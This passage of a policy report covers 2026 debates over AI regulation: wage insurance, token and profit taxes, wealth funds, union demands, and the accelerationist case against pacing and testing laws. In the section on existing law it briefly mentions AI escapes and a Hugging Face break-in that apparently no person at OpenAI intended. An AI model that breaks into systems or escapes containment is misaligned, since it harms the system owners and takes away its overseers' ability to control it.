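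Companies would have reasons to keep such plans vague, since a precise promise to shut something down limits what they can do later. Mengesha suggests making them post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. In the second half of its framework, Anthropic addresses the public side of the same problem by asking governments to invest in disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. These take years to build, so a government that waited for the first failed test would start too late.

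## Support for workers: wage insurance, taxes on AI and income guarantees

The bills on catastrophic risk would do nothing for a paralegal whose firm buys software to do her work. But Anthropic published its plan for testing models alongside a plan for people who lose their jobs, and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. The demands for safeguards and for worker support both come from the forecast that AI will do most mental work better than people within a few years. Someone who expects this has reason to worry about what terrorists could do with AI and about how people will earn a living.

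There is also a political reason to support workers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that nearly 80% of Americans polled said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. Amodei thinks public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for economic anxiety, and he expects that anxiety to keep surfacing in such ways until someone deals with it directly.

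Safeguards against catastrophic risk and support for workers are logically independent demands. Governments should test whether models can help make biological weapons even if nobody ever loses a job to AI, and wage insurance would be useful even if every model were harmless. The two demands can also conflict. A tax on AI use raises more money when people use more AI, so a government that relied on it to pay for jobs would lose revenue by slowing the industry down. A halt would prevent much of the job loss, but it would also prevent the growth that is expected to fund support for workers. Pacing serves both demands better because it gives workers and safety researchers more time.

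In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht doubts that fear of unemployment will create support for strict AI rules. The young, urban office workers most exposed to AI tend to vote Democratic, while building data centres creates manual jobs in Republican states. Republicans could therefore present AI as a trade-off that favours their own voters. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which was new when Leicht wrote this in 2025, already contained hints of that message.

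### Growth without jobs

Politicians usually assume that growth is hard to achieve and that redistribution puts some of it at risk. Amodei thinks AI could reverse the problem, making growth easier to achieve and its gains harder to share. Earlier machines took over some tasks and workers moved to others, but AI may replace human thinking in general, and quickly enough to take over the new tasks before people have retrained for them. The same abilities would speed up science and business. He fears the economy could get stuck in a state of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality".

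Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60 of it. AI then doubles output to $200, but the workers' share falls from 60% to 25%, so they receive $50, a sixth less than before. Part of the other $150 could easily cover their loss, but only if somebody collects it and pays it to them.

The usual reply is that automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. Amodei made this argument in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). A month later he wrote that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. The two statements are compatible, because the first holds only while AI cannot do the remaining 10%.

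Anthropic's economists have built an interactive model of these possibilities but don't predict which will happen. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) reports that in the extreme case, the economy grows at more than seven times its current pace, AI displaces nearly 14% of workers, and fewer than half of them find new jobs. In the mildest case, workers notice little. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects something in between, where AI improves very fast but businesses adopt it slowly.

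### What has happened to jobs so far

Amodei said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The five years end in 2030, but neither had happened by October 2026, when CBS News reported that most AI-related layoffs had been in the technology industry. In July, Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, reviewed 18 months of the company's research and saw no significant impact on the United States.

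The clearest warning comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), for which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of Americans. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. AI may not explain all of it, because interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The researchers did try to remove the effects of shocks to individual firms.

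McCrory and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff looked for the same pattern in early 2026. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. Both findings could be right, because a company can stop recruiting graduates without laying anyone off, and graduates who then take worse jobs or stay at university don't count as unemployed.

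Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found smaller effects in Denmark, where they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had changed neither, and the data ruled out average effects of more than about 2%. This is good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT had already transformed work. But the records end in 2024, when models could do far less than they can now, so they are poor evidence about the effects of AI on work in 2028.

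### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

In his June essay, Amodei asks for better measurement of job losses, incentives to keep people employed and, if demand for human work falls permanently, long-term income support. In a separate Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026) matches these measures to the severity of the disruption.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Wage insurance; training grants; tax credits for retaining staff; easier occupational licensing; capital accounts |
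| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Income support for much of the workforce, perhaps through basic income or a wealth fund, with new taxes to pay for it |

Before any of this, Anthropic wants governments to repair the computer systems that pay unemployment benefits, many of which were overwhelmed during the pandemic. It also wants AI companies to report how their customers use AI, and a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble. Congress also has bills on measuring AI's effects on jobs, including one from Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Josh Hawley that would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

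Anthropic would support rules on how fast companies replace workers if unemployment reached 10%. As with pacing, the rules would have to cover every firm, so that none lost out by slowing down alone.

The unemployment rate is a convenient trigger, but it can understate job losses. Suppose AI puts 10 workers in every 100 out of a job and 4 of them give up looking. The official rate would be only 6.3%, because 6 people would be counted as unemployed in a labour force of 96. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch wages and labour force participation as well. The threshold for its highest tier is also vague. The modern monthly series for US unemployment peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are around 25%, and the gap between those figures represents millions of jobs.

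Other proposals would act sooner. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would start an automatic federal response once unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters. Under Senator Ron Wyden's bill, unemployment benefits would last 52 weeks, twice the usual maximum, once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%.

Anthropic has also pledged $350 million, of which $150 million pays for Claude Corps, a fellowship for people early in their careers. The other $200 million will fund outside research, mostly in grants of $5–30 million, according to Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Possible projects include guaranteed jobs for displaced workers and a "fire drill" in which a state would rapidly expand a retraining programme to see whether it still worked. DeVaan, a critic, told Fortune (2026) that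 governments should research AI's effects themselves instead of leaving it to AI companies.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. If a worker's salary falls from $80,000 to $50,000, a scheme that covers half the loss pays $15,000 a year, bringing the worker's income to $65,000. A cap of $10,000 a year would reduce that income to $60,000. If the capped payments stop after two years, the worker's income falls back to $50,000. Over ten years at the lower salary, the scheme replaces $20,000 of a $300,000 loss.

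The insurance also affects which job the worker takes. Suppose the same person could wait for an offer of $60,000, which without insurance would bring in $10,000 more than the first job. If the scheme covers half the loss with no cap, the first job brings in $65,000 and the second $70,000, so the gain from waiting falls to $5,000. That gets people back to work faster, but may steer some into jobs below their abilities. In a footnote, Amodei describes a more generous version that covers the whole loss. Both jobs would then bring in $80,000, and the worker would have no immediate financial reason to look for the better one. Anthropic's framework calls for a cap and a time limit. With a cap of $10,000 a year, this worker would receive the full $10,000 in either job and so have as much reason to wait as without insurance.

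The best American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over could get half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 in total over two years, if their new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. The worker in the example would just qualify, if old enough, and would reach the $10,000 limit in eight months.

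*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compares people who lost their jobs just before and just after reaching the qualifying age. It finds that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time unemployed. It calculates that the programme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower spending on benefits.

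A Canadian trial in the 1990s was less encouraging, although it had a stronger design because it offered wage insurance to workers chosen by lottery. The insurance covered 75% of lost earnings for up to two years if a laid-off worker found a full-time job within about six months. The offer raised full-time employment by only a few percentage points and hardly reduced spending on unemployment benefits. A German scheme for older workers attracted few claimants.

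Wage insurance may well help when unemployment is at 5% and workers who lose their jobs can find others. It pays nothing to people who can't find work, so it would be least useful in the high unemployment that worries Amodei most.

### Retraining

Government retraining has a mixed record. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants to programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act or to a comparison group. Adults who got into the programmes earned modestly more over the next 30 months, but young people did not. A later federal trial offered some people counselling and job-search help, and others the same help plus money for training. This help raised earnings, but researchers detected no further gain from the training money in the first 30 months.

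Short courses designed with particular employers have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that participants' earnings rose by more than 10%. But the programmes were fairly small and screened their applicants, and nobody knows whether they would work for a million laid-off office workers at once. An Anthropic-funded "fire drill" could provide some evidence.

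Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a tax credit for 30% of what companies spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. An employer would have to spend $8,333 on an employee to get the maximum. Some of the money from Anthropic's proposed credits for keeping workers would go to companies that were not planning layoffs. If 100 workers each brought their employer a $5,000 credit and 20 of them would otherwise have lost their jobs, the government would pay $25,000 for each job it saved.

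Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, doubts that any of these measures suits mass unemployment. In *The A.I. Token Tax* in the New York Times, he compared relying on job training to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". He wants the government to create jobs and wants AI companies to pay for them.

### A tax on tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already count them to bill customers, which makes them tempting to tax. The revenue from a token tax would be the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token and the tax rate.

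Tunguz quotes Google's statement that its models were processing over 10 billion tokens a minute for customers at the end of 2025, or about 5.3 quadrillion a year. The table shows what Google would owe on those tokens at two assumed prices, first with a 2% tax on their value and then with a flat tax of 50 cents per million tokens.

| Price per million tokens | Annual sales | 2% tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
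| $2.00 | $10.5 billion | $210 million | $2.6 billion |
| $0.20 | $1.05 billion | $21 million | $2.6 billion |

The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a flat tax of slightly under 50 cents, which he thinks would initially raise around $10 billion a year, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. A flat tax doesn't shrink when prices fall. But for the product in the second row, the tax would be two and a half times the price, and many customers would leave.

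Token counts also include a lot of work that nobody pays for. ValueTheMarkets' *Google's Token Processing* puts the total for all Google products, including the AI summaries in Google Search, at 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. The Decoder calls an earlier total mostly a measure of computing effort.

Another problem with a flat tax on tokens is that each company decides what a token is. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT and Claude. A company that redesigned its model to use tokens twice as long would halve its count and its tax bill.

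Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August 2026, tries to prevent this. A company would pay the higher of 2% of the market value of the tokens it processed and 3% of its revenue from AI services, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA. A company that sold $10 billion of tokens at market price would pay $300 million, since 3% of its revenue is more than the $200 million it would owe on the tokens' value. The token calculation matters only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue, as they might be if it gave a popular chatbot away.

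The "token tax" is therefore mostly a tax on revenue, which is probably better than taxing tokens. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) favours taxing revenue because revenue rises with the value that AI produces, while a company can redefine its tokens.

Both rates would rise with unemployment. The bill uses a broader measure of unemployment that includes people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work. If all four people who gave up in the earlier example had done so for that reason, unemployment by this measure would be 10% instead of 6.3%. The revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund full-time jobs with health insurance and paid family leave in areas such as housing construction and child care.

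The starting rates would not pay for many jobs. Suppose the companies covered by the tax sell $100 billion of AI services a year. A 3% tax would raise $3 billion, enough for 40,000 jobs at $75,000 each. If unemployment rose from 5% to 10%, about 8.5 million more Americans would be out of work, and jobs for all of them would cost roughly $640 billion a year, more than six times the companies' total sales. Casar's plan could pay for that many jobs only if AI sales had grown enormously by then, which they might well have if AI had replaced that many people.

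Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wants the government to start collecting an AI "token tax" now and decide later how to spend it. But *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the revenue generally has to be earmarked to reach the people the tax is meant to help. California voters did this in 2016 when they raised tobacco taxes and set aside part of the money for prevention programmes in schools.

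### Who ends up paying

The AI company pays the tax, but others may bear the cost. Suppose a law firm buys $1 million of AI services and the provider owes $30,000 in tax on the sale. If the firm can't easily switch, the provider can raise its price by $30,000, and the firm may then charge its clients more or pay its staff less. If the firm has a good untaxed alternative, the provider has to keep its price down, and its shareholders lose the $30,000. Some firms might hire a person instead of buying AI services, as Casar hopes.

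The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that taxes on chips, electricity and data centres add to costs at every stage of production and reduce investment, which lowers wages. Its argument is strongest against taxes on equipment and somewhat weaker against a tax on finished AI services. Anthropic says evidence is lacking on who would bear such taxes, and its research fund may pay for studies of the question.

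Accelerationists add that customers could turn to foreign models. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) predicts that a tax on computing power would slow productivity, send investment abroad and do little for workers. According to PYMNTS, the economist Pascual Restrepo told the Wall Street Journal that such a tax would also make drug discovery and weather forecasting more expensive. Casar's bill partly addresses foreign and open models by taxing companies that run an open model themselves to cut workforce costs, but it would be hard to prove what a company used the model for. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer graduates without laying anyone off.

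### Taxing profits and capital instead

Many tax specialists would rather tax capital more heavily than single out AI. The federal government depends on taxing wages. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes to raise $404 billion. If AI shifted income from workers to shareholders, the government could lose revenue just as more people needed help.

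*How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by as much as $216 billion, or 3.3%, by 2030. It projects a smaller increase if the gains go mainly to capital, which the government taxes more lightly. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution conclude that Congress should reform capital taxation generally. They warn that a special AI tax would do far less than its supporters hope (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*).

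The present tax system also favours machines over workers. Wamhoff and colleagues compare a business that pays $500,000 for a machine over ten years with one that pays an employee the same amount. The machine's buyer can deduct the whole cost in the year of purchase, while the employer has to spread the deduction over ten years. At the 21% corporate tax rate, each business eventually saves $105,000, but at 5% interest the delay costs the employer about $20,000. The employer also owes about $38,000 in payroll taxes. Removing this bias would help workers without requiring Congress to define AI.

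The Tax Foundation also wants neutral treatment of investment, but opposes bills that would end the immediate deduction for data centres alone. It prefers to tax the profits that data centres produce. Senator Mark Kelly would tax profits much more aggressively than the foundation has in mind. His Make AI Work for Americans Act includes a 50% tax on the AI industry's excess profits, along with taxes on AI use and digital advertising. These taxes would pay into a fund that workers who need retraining could draw on.

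### Accounts, a wealth fund and basic income

In 2025, Congress created investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each child born from 2025 through 2028. Anthropic wants to eventually extend the accounts to all working-age adults and allow the accounts to hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds. At an annual return of 7%, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years but only $1,400 in five. Anthropic admits that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon.

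Sanders's wealth fund would start much larger. His bill would make the biggest AI companies hand over half their stock, initially worth around $7 trillion, and would pay out 5% of the fund's value every year. The payout would initially be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 for each American. Supporters also want the public to have a say in running the companies, which is one of the populists' main arguments.

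A basic income large enough to live on would cost far more. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would take about $3.2 trillion a year, more than the government expects to collect from payroll and corporate taxes combined in 2026. Amodei suggests taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. His plan relies on fast growth to create the tax base, so it would be hard to afford if AI destroyed jobs without making the economy much richer.

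The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income, which Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second. The effect was modest, but everyone in the study could still look for work in a normal economy. Casar calls a small basic income for everyone "dystopic" because Americans want to contribute.

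In April 2026, OpenAI published its own ideas, including safety nets that would expand automatically and payments to citizens from the growth that AI creates (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the company also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners and trials of a four-day week at full pay. Altman later met Sanders to discuss a public stake in AI companies. Even Trump told reporters in June that AI executives might be "giving back" to the public and that the public would become very rich (Huamani, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, 2026).

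### What the unions want

In October 2025, the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, set out demands on AI that include stronger rights to bargain over new technology, limits on surveillance and other harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, training, and a role for workers in developing AI. Most of these demands concern control over AI while people still have jobs, whereas Anthropic's framework mainly addresses job loss. None of the framework's tools would strengthen collective bargaining.

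Unions have tried to get such control by law. In 2025 California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, but Newsom vetoed it. Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's proposed AI charter goes further. It would require each AI company to have a union representative on its board, recognise its workers' unions and bargain with them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

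The building trades are in a different position because AI creates work for them. A data centre needs hundreds or thousands of electricians, pipefitters and labourers during construction but only a small permanent staff, so these workers benefit only while companies keep building. In 2025 Google agreed to fund a programme, run jointly by the electricians' union and employers, to train 100,000 electrical workers. The building trades can support tests for dangerous models without losing anything, but their members would lose jobs under a data-centre moratorium or a halt to frontier AI.

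Teachers' unions help fund the industry's critics, and Gage counts them among the backers of the AI Populists. But they also work with AI companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Writers and actors have won some of the strongest protections through union contracts, without an act of Congress. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Their contract lets writers refuse to use AI and bars studios from treating AI output as source material, which could have reduced writers' pay and credit. Actors struck for 118 days that year and won rules requiring consent and payment for digital replicas. The contracts don't protect workers outside them, such as freelance illustrators.

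Payment for past use of creative work is another source of conflict with the safeguards coalition. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the actors' union urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024, so a union that fights AI companies over consent and pay can still support rules to prevent catastrophes.

### How much a promise costs

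Companies can promise to share their wealth at little cost as long as no law sets the amount. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but its framework proposes no tax rate. For the highest tier, it lists several possible taxes but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Some of these taxes, such as a broad tax on consumption, would fall mostly on other people. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the company offered research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Neither company replied when Fortune asked whether it supported the taxes and public ownership proposed in Congress, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

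Caution about taxing AI is partly justified, because nobody knows how many jobs AI will destroy, and a tax designed for the wrong scenario could do harm. A company that paid a large share of its revenue to displaced workers would also lose ground to rivals that paid nothing, but that is a reason to support a tax on every company. Anthropic has been much less specific about taxes than about catastrophic risk, on which it has circulated a draft bill.

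The money already pledged is small relative to the problem. Wage insurance that paid $10,000 a year to a million people would cost $10 billion annually, and Anthropic's $350 million would cover 35,000 of them for one year. Anthropic's plan for a public benefit fund, which it disclosed before its stock-market listing, is a larger commitment. The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Anthropic would contribute 5% of its shares, plus 2% for every 50% that the company grows above a baseline. The first contribution would be worth $50 billion for each trillion dollars that Anthropic is worth. If the fund shared that $50 billion equally among all Americans, each would get a single payment of about $150.

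Anthropic has said that the fund might give to nonprofits or directly to particular groups of people, and the terms can change. A laid-off worker would have no right to money from the fund. Under Wyden's bill, the same worker could claim benefits for a year once unemployment reached 8.5%, regardless of Anthropic's share price.

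## The accelerationist case against new rules

Accelerationists think that testing laws, pacing and taxes on AI would do more harm than the dangers that worry the safeguards coalition. Their case combines claims about the benefits of AI, regulators' ignorance, the advantages of large companies, China's behaviour and the reach of existing law. These claims are largely independent, so refuting one does not refute the others.

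### From a manifesto to a legislative programme

The camp takes its name from effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the movement and later signed the petition against Anthropic, argued that life and civilisation grow by capturing more energy, and that people should speed this up instead of trying to steer it. Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas included existential risk and tech ethics.

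Andreessen's firm, a16z, now makes more ordinary demands. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* asks Congress for parental controls on chatbots, public money for computing and research, and a short fact sheet about each powerful model. The firm wants Congress to take the lead on how companies develop models, while states police harmful uses. It discusses its slogan, "Regulate use, not development", in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*.

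David Sacks was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks accepted a voluntary slowdown but told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop seeking an antitrust waiver or a government approval process. He objects only to forcing others to slow down, whereas the manifesto treated slowing down itself as close to murder.

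Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the software company Palantir and owns a small stake in Anthropic, has a similar objection. CNA's *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* quotes him as saying that "Safety is a real thing" but that he does not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy".

### The cost of delay

The central moral argument in Andreessen's manifesto is that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and it is a serious argument. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would eventually let medicine prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing that by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. People wouldn't recognize those deaths as the result of a delay, so politicians have little reason to count them.

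Amodei agrees about the benefits, but thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On these figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 0.075 percentage points. An accelerationist can answer that the deaths from disease are certain while the extinction figure is a guess, and that nobody has shown that waiting makes AI safer.

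The estimate of 6 million deaths may also be too high. Pacing would delay better models, but doctors and scientists could keep using existing ones, and a new drug needs years of trials whichever model found it. It would help to know how much medical progress depends on the next generation of models, and how much safety researchers achieve with more time. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026. If they published what their safety teams learned in those weeks, people could better judge the value of a longer delay.

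Accelerationists also expect higher incomes. Andreessen has predicted a "massive jobs boom" and called AI a "universal basic superpower", according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*, a hostile article that quotes him at length. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that programmers who use AI now work longer hours than ever because they are so productive. In the same conversation, he praised AI workers for never getting sick or filing complaints, qualities that also give employers reasons to replace people. The employment studies so far are compatible with a boom, but they cover weaker models than today's.

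### What regulators know

A legislator who writes a safety standard for AI must guess which dangers will matter in two years. Rules about how AI is used avoid this problem because judges and regulators already know what fraud or discrimination looks like. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that supporters of use-based rules want developers to be free to experiment without licences or "thickets of technical standards". Andreessen Horowitz says governments should manage AI's capabilities according to "evidence, not headlines".

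Amodei conceded much of this when he described how most of Anthropic's effort under its own safety policy had gone to requirements that hardly mattered. If a frontier company can choose the wrong tests for its own models, a government department can too.

The coalition responds by leaving the choice of tests to licensed evaluators, as in the FRONTIER Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier rules to large developers as organisations, instead of to particular models or uses. A regulator could then examine how a company manages risk without first having to define a safe model.

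Governments can also hire people who understand the technology. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release since 2024, with the companies' consent. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, considers this testing rigorous and wants it to remain voluntary. Its praise weakens the claim that officials cannot learn enough, though a government may be better at finding a flaw than at deciding whether the flaw justifies blocking a model. One could test both abilities by giving the same model to federal testers, private evaluators and the developer, then comparing their predictions with what happened after release.

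### Small companies and open models

A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10% from one with $50 million. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, on this point: "paperwork favors the powerful". The firm also suspects the motives of some campaigners. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* claims that advocacy groups take money from established corporations that benefit when fear leads to rules.

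Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) adds the libertarian objection that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer companies. If companies hide their best models because of that fear, outsiders can't check them for faults.

European privacy law offers some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%. The market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, and Google was among the firms that gained share. But that law covers nearly every business that handles personal data, whereas supporters of a federal AI framework say in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that its safety duties would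 fall on large frontier developers.

The comparison therefore applies best to companies approaching the thresholds and to developers of open models. If several new frontier developers appear over the next few years despite the laws in California and New York, the fear that regulation will create an oligopoly will look exaggerated. A lack of new entrants would be harder to interpret, because training a frontier model already costs more than most companies can raise.

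### The race with China

The argument about China has the most influence in Washington. If AI will determine which country has the strongest economy and army, and China's government will not slow down, an American slowdown gives an authoritarian state the advantage in both. The Dossier calls pacing "unilateral disarmament". The argument can persuade even people who are very worried about AI, because a dangerous technology may be worse in China's hands than in America's.

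*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media first responded to Amodei's essay by calling pacing a strategy to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and "malicious competition", but also called for countries to work together.

China could also gain customers without reaching the frontier first. As War on the Rocks points out, Chinese models are cheap and nearly as good as the best American ones, so every unpredictable interruption in access to American models gives foreign governments and developers a reason to switch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly warned about the Trump administration's restrictions on new models. War on the Rocks concluded that the United States needs a formal review body, since companies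 and customers can plan around a known procedure.

Amodei's plan is meant to preserve the American lead by keeping chips from China while companies slow down. If the lead is nine months and China's pace does not change, a two-month delay would reduce the lead to seven months, but a one-year delay would put China three months ahead. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a long American pause than against a test that takes a few weeks. It also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If Soares is right that a superintelligence would escape human control, it would not matter which country built it.

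Many accelerationists have weakened their own case by opposing strict chip controls. According to Leicht, the tech right in the White House resisted pressure to tighten controls on exports to China. Its supporters believe foreign dependence on American technology is itself an advantage. But chips are among the things China most needs to catch up, so anyone who thinks the race will decide the century should hesitate to sell them.

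Some evidence could come fairly soon. Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable for nineteen days in June, and usage data could show whether customers moved to Chinese models and stayed there. A modest agreement with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, would test whether its government accepts inspection, before a larger agreement depends on it.

### Existing law

Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and a company whose hiring software discriminates is breaking civil rights law. Andreessen Horowitz wants prosecutors and regulators to have more money and technical staff to bring such cases. It would accept new laws from Congress where the Justice Department finds a gap. Sacks relies on product liability for AI companies. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes his warning that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their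 products enable a truly damaging cyberattack.

The European Union is also strengthening liability. From 9 December 2026, its law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. But the EU also has an AI Act, so it has not had to choose between liability and regulation. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product.

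Existing law works best when there is an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay. The Hugging Face break-in shows one of the gaps. American computer-crime law generally applies to people who intentionally break into a system, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack. A civil lawsuit could still succeed, and large damages followed by better containment would support Sacks's argument. But the damage from a catastrophe would exceed any company's ability to pay, and nobody can sue over an incident that a company keeps secret. At a panel on the summer's escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate.

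Andreessen Horowitz also claims that AI creates no new net risk in cybersecurity because it helps defenders as much as attackers. That could be true if defenders patch flaws as fast as attackers find them, but many hospitals and small utilities do not. Defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology, because copying a virus takes less time than developing and distributing a vaccine.

The firm seems to recognise this, because its roadmap suggests a federal office to test whether AI can help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks or evade human control. The roadmap does not require developers to submit models to that office or act on the results. Its fact sheets would state who built a model, its release date, its purpose and the languages it supports, but not whether it can help someone make a pathogen. The firm and the safeguards coalition therefore disagree less than the manifesto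 suggests, and mostly about whether companies should have binding duties.

### People who doubt the danger and people who distrust the remedy

Accelerationists give two very different reasons for opposing the same bill. Trump has said that robots will not take over the world. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismisses predictions of an AI apocalypse as unscientific. The Indian Express reports that he also thinks companies should slow down if they believe their own systems are becoming uncontrollable. Huang has an interest in the AI race continuing because Nvidia sells the chips used in it.

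Sceptics of this kind often cite GPT-2, a language model from 2019. OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the largest version for about nine months because people might use it for propaganda or spam, and then found "no strong evidence of misuse". The company was probably too cautious. But GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about the safety of models that break into computer networks.

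Lonsdale and the former Twitter chief Jack Dorsey accept that AI can be dangerous. Dorsey supports independent evaluation and tougher scrutiny of dangerous capabilities, but he opposes rules that would let the leading laboratories control frontier AI, and he wants strong open models to compete with them. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, thinks safety advocates let hypothetical catastrophes outweigh present costs. Müller and Spielkamp, from the AI ethics camp, make much the same complaint. Sankar also called the safety movement "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age".

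Sacks moves between the two positions. In April he said that Anthropic was good at releasing products and at "scaring people". In September he conceded that unreleased models might be scary enough to justify a delay, as long as the companies did not demand anything from others.

The distinction matters to anyone trying to pass a law. A serious accident might change Huang's mind, but it might only make Dorsey more afraid of what governments and big companies would do in response. Exempting small developers and proving that evaluators are independent could win Dorsey's support, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to accept even a well-designed law.

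### Trump and Vance reject pacing

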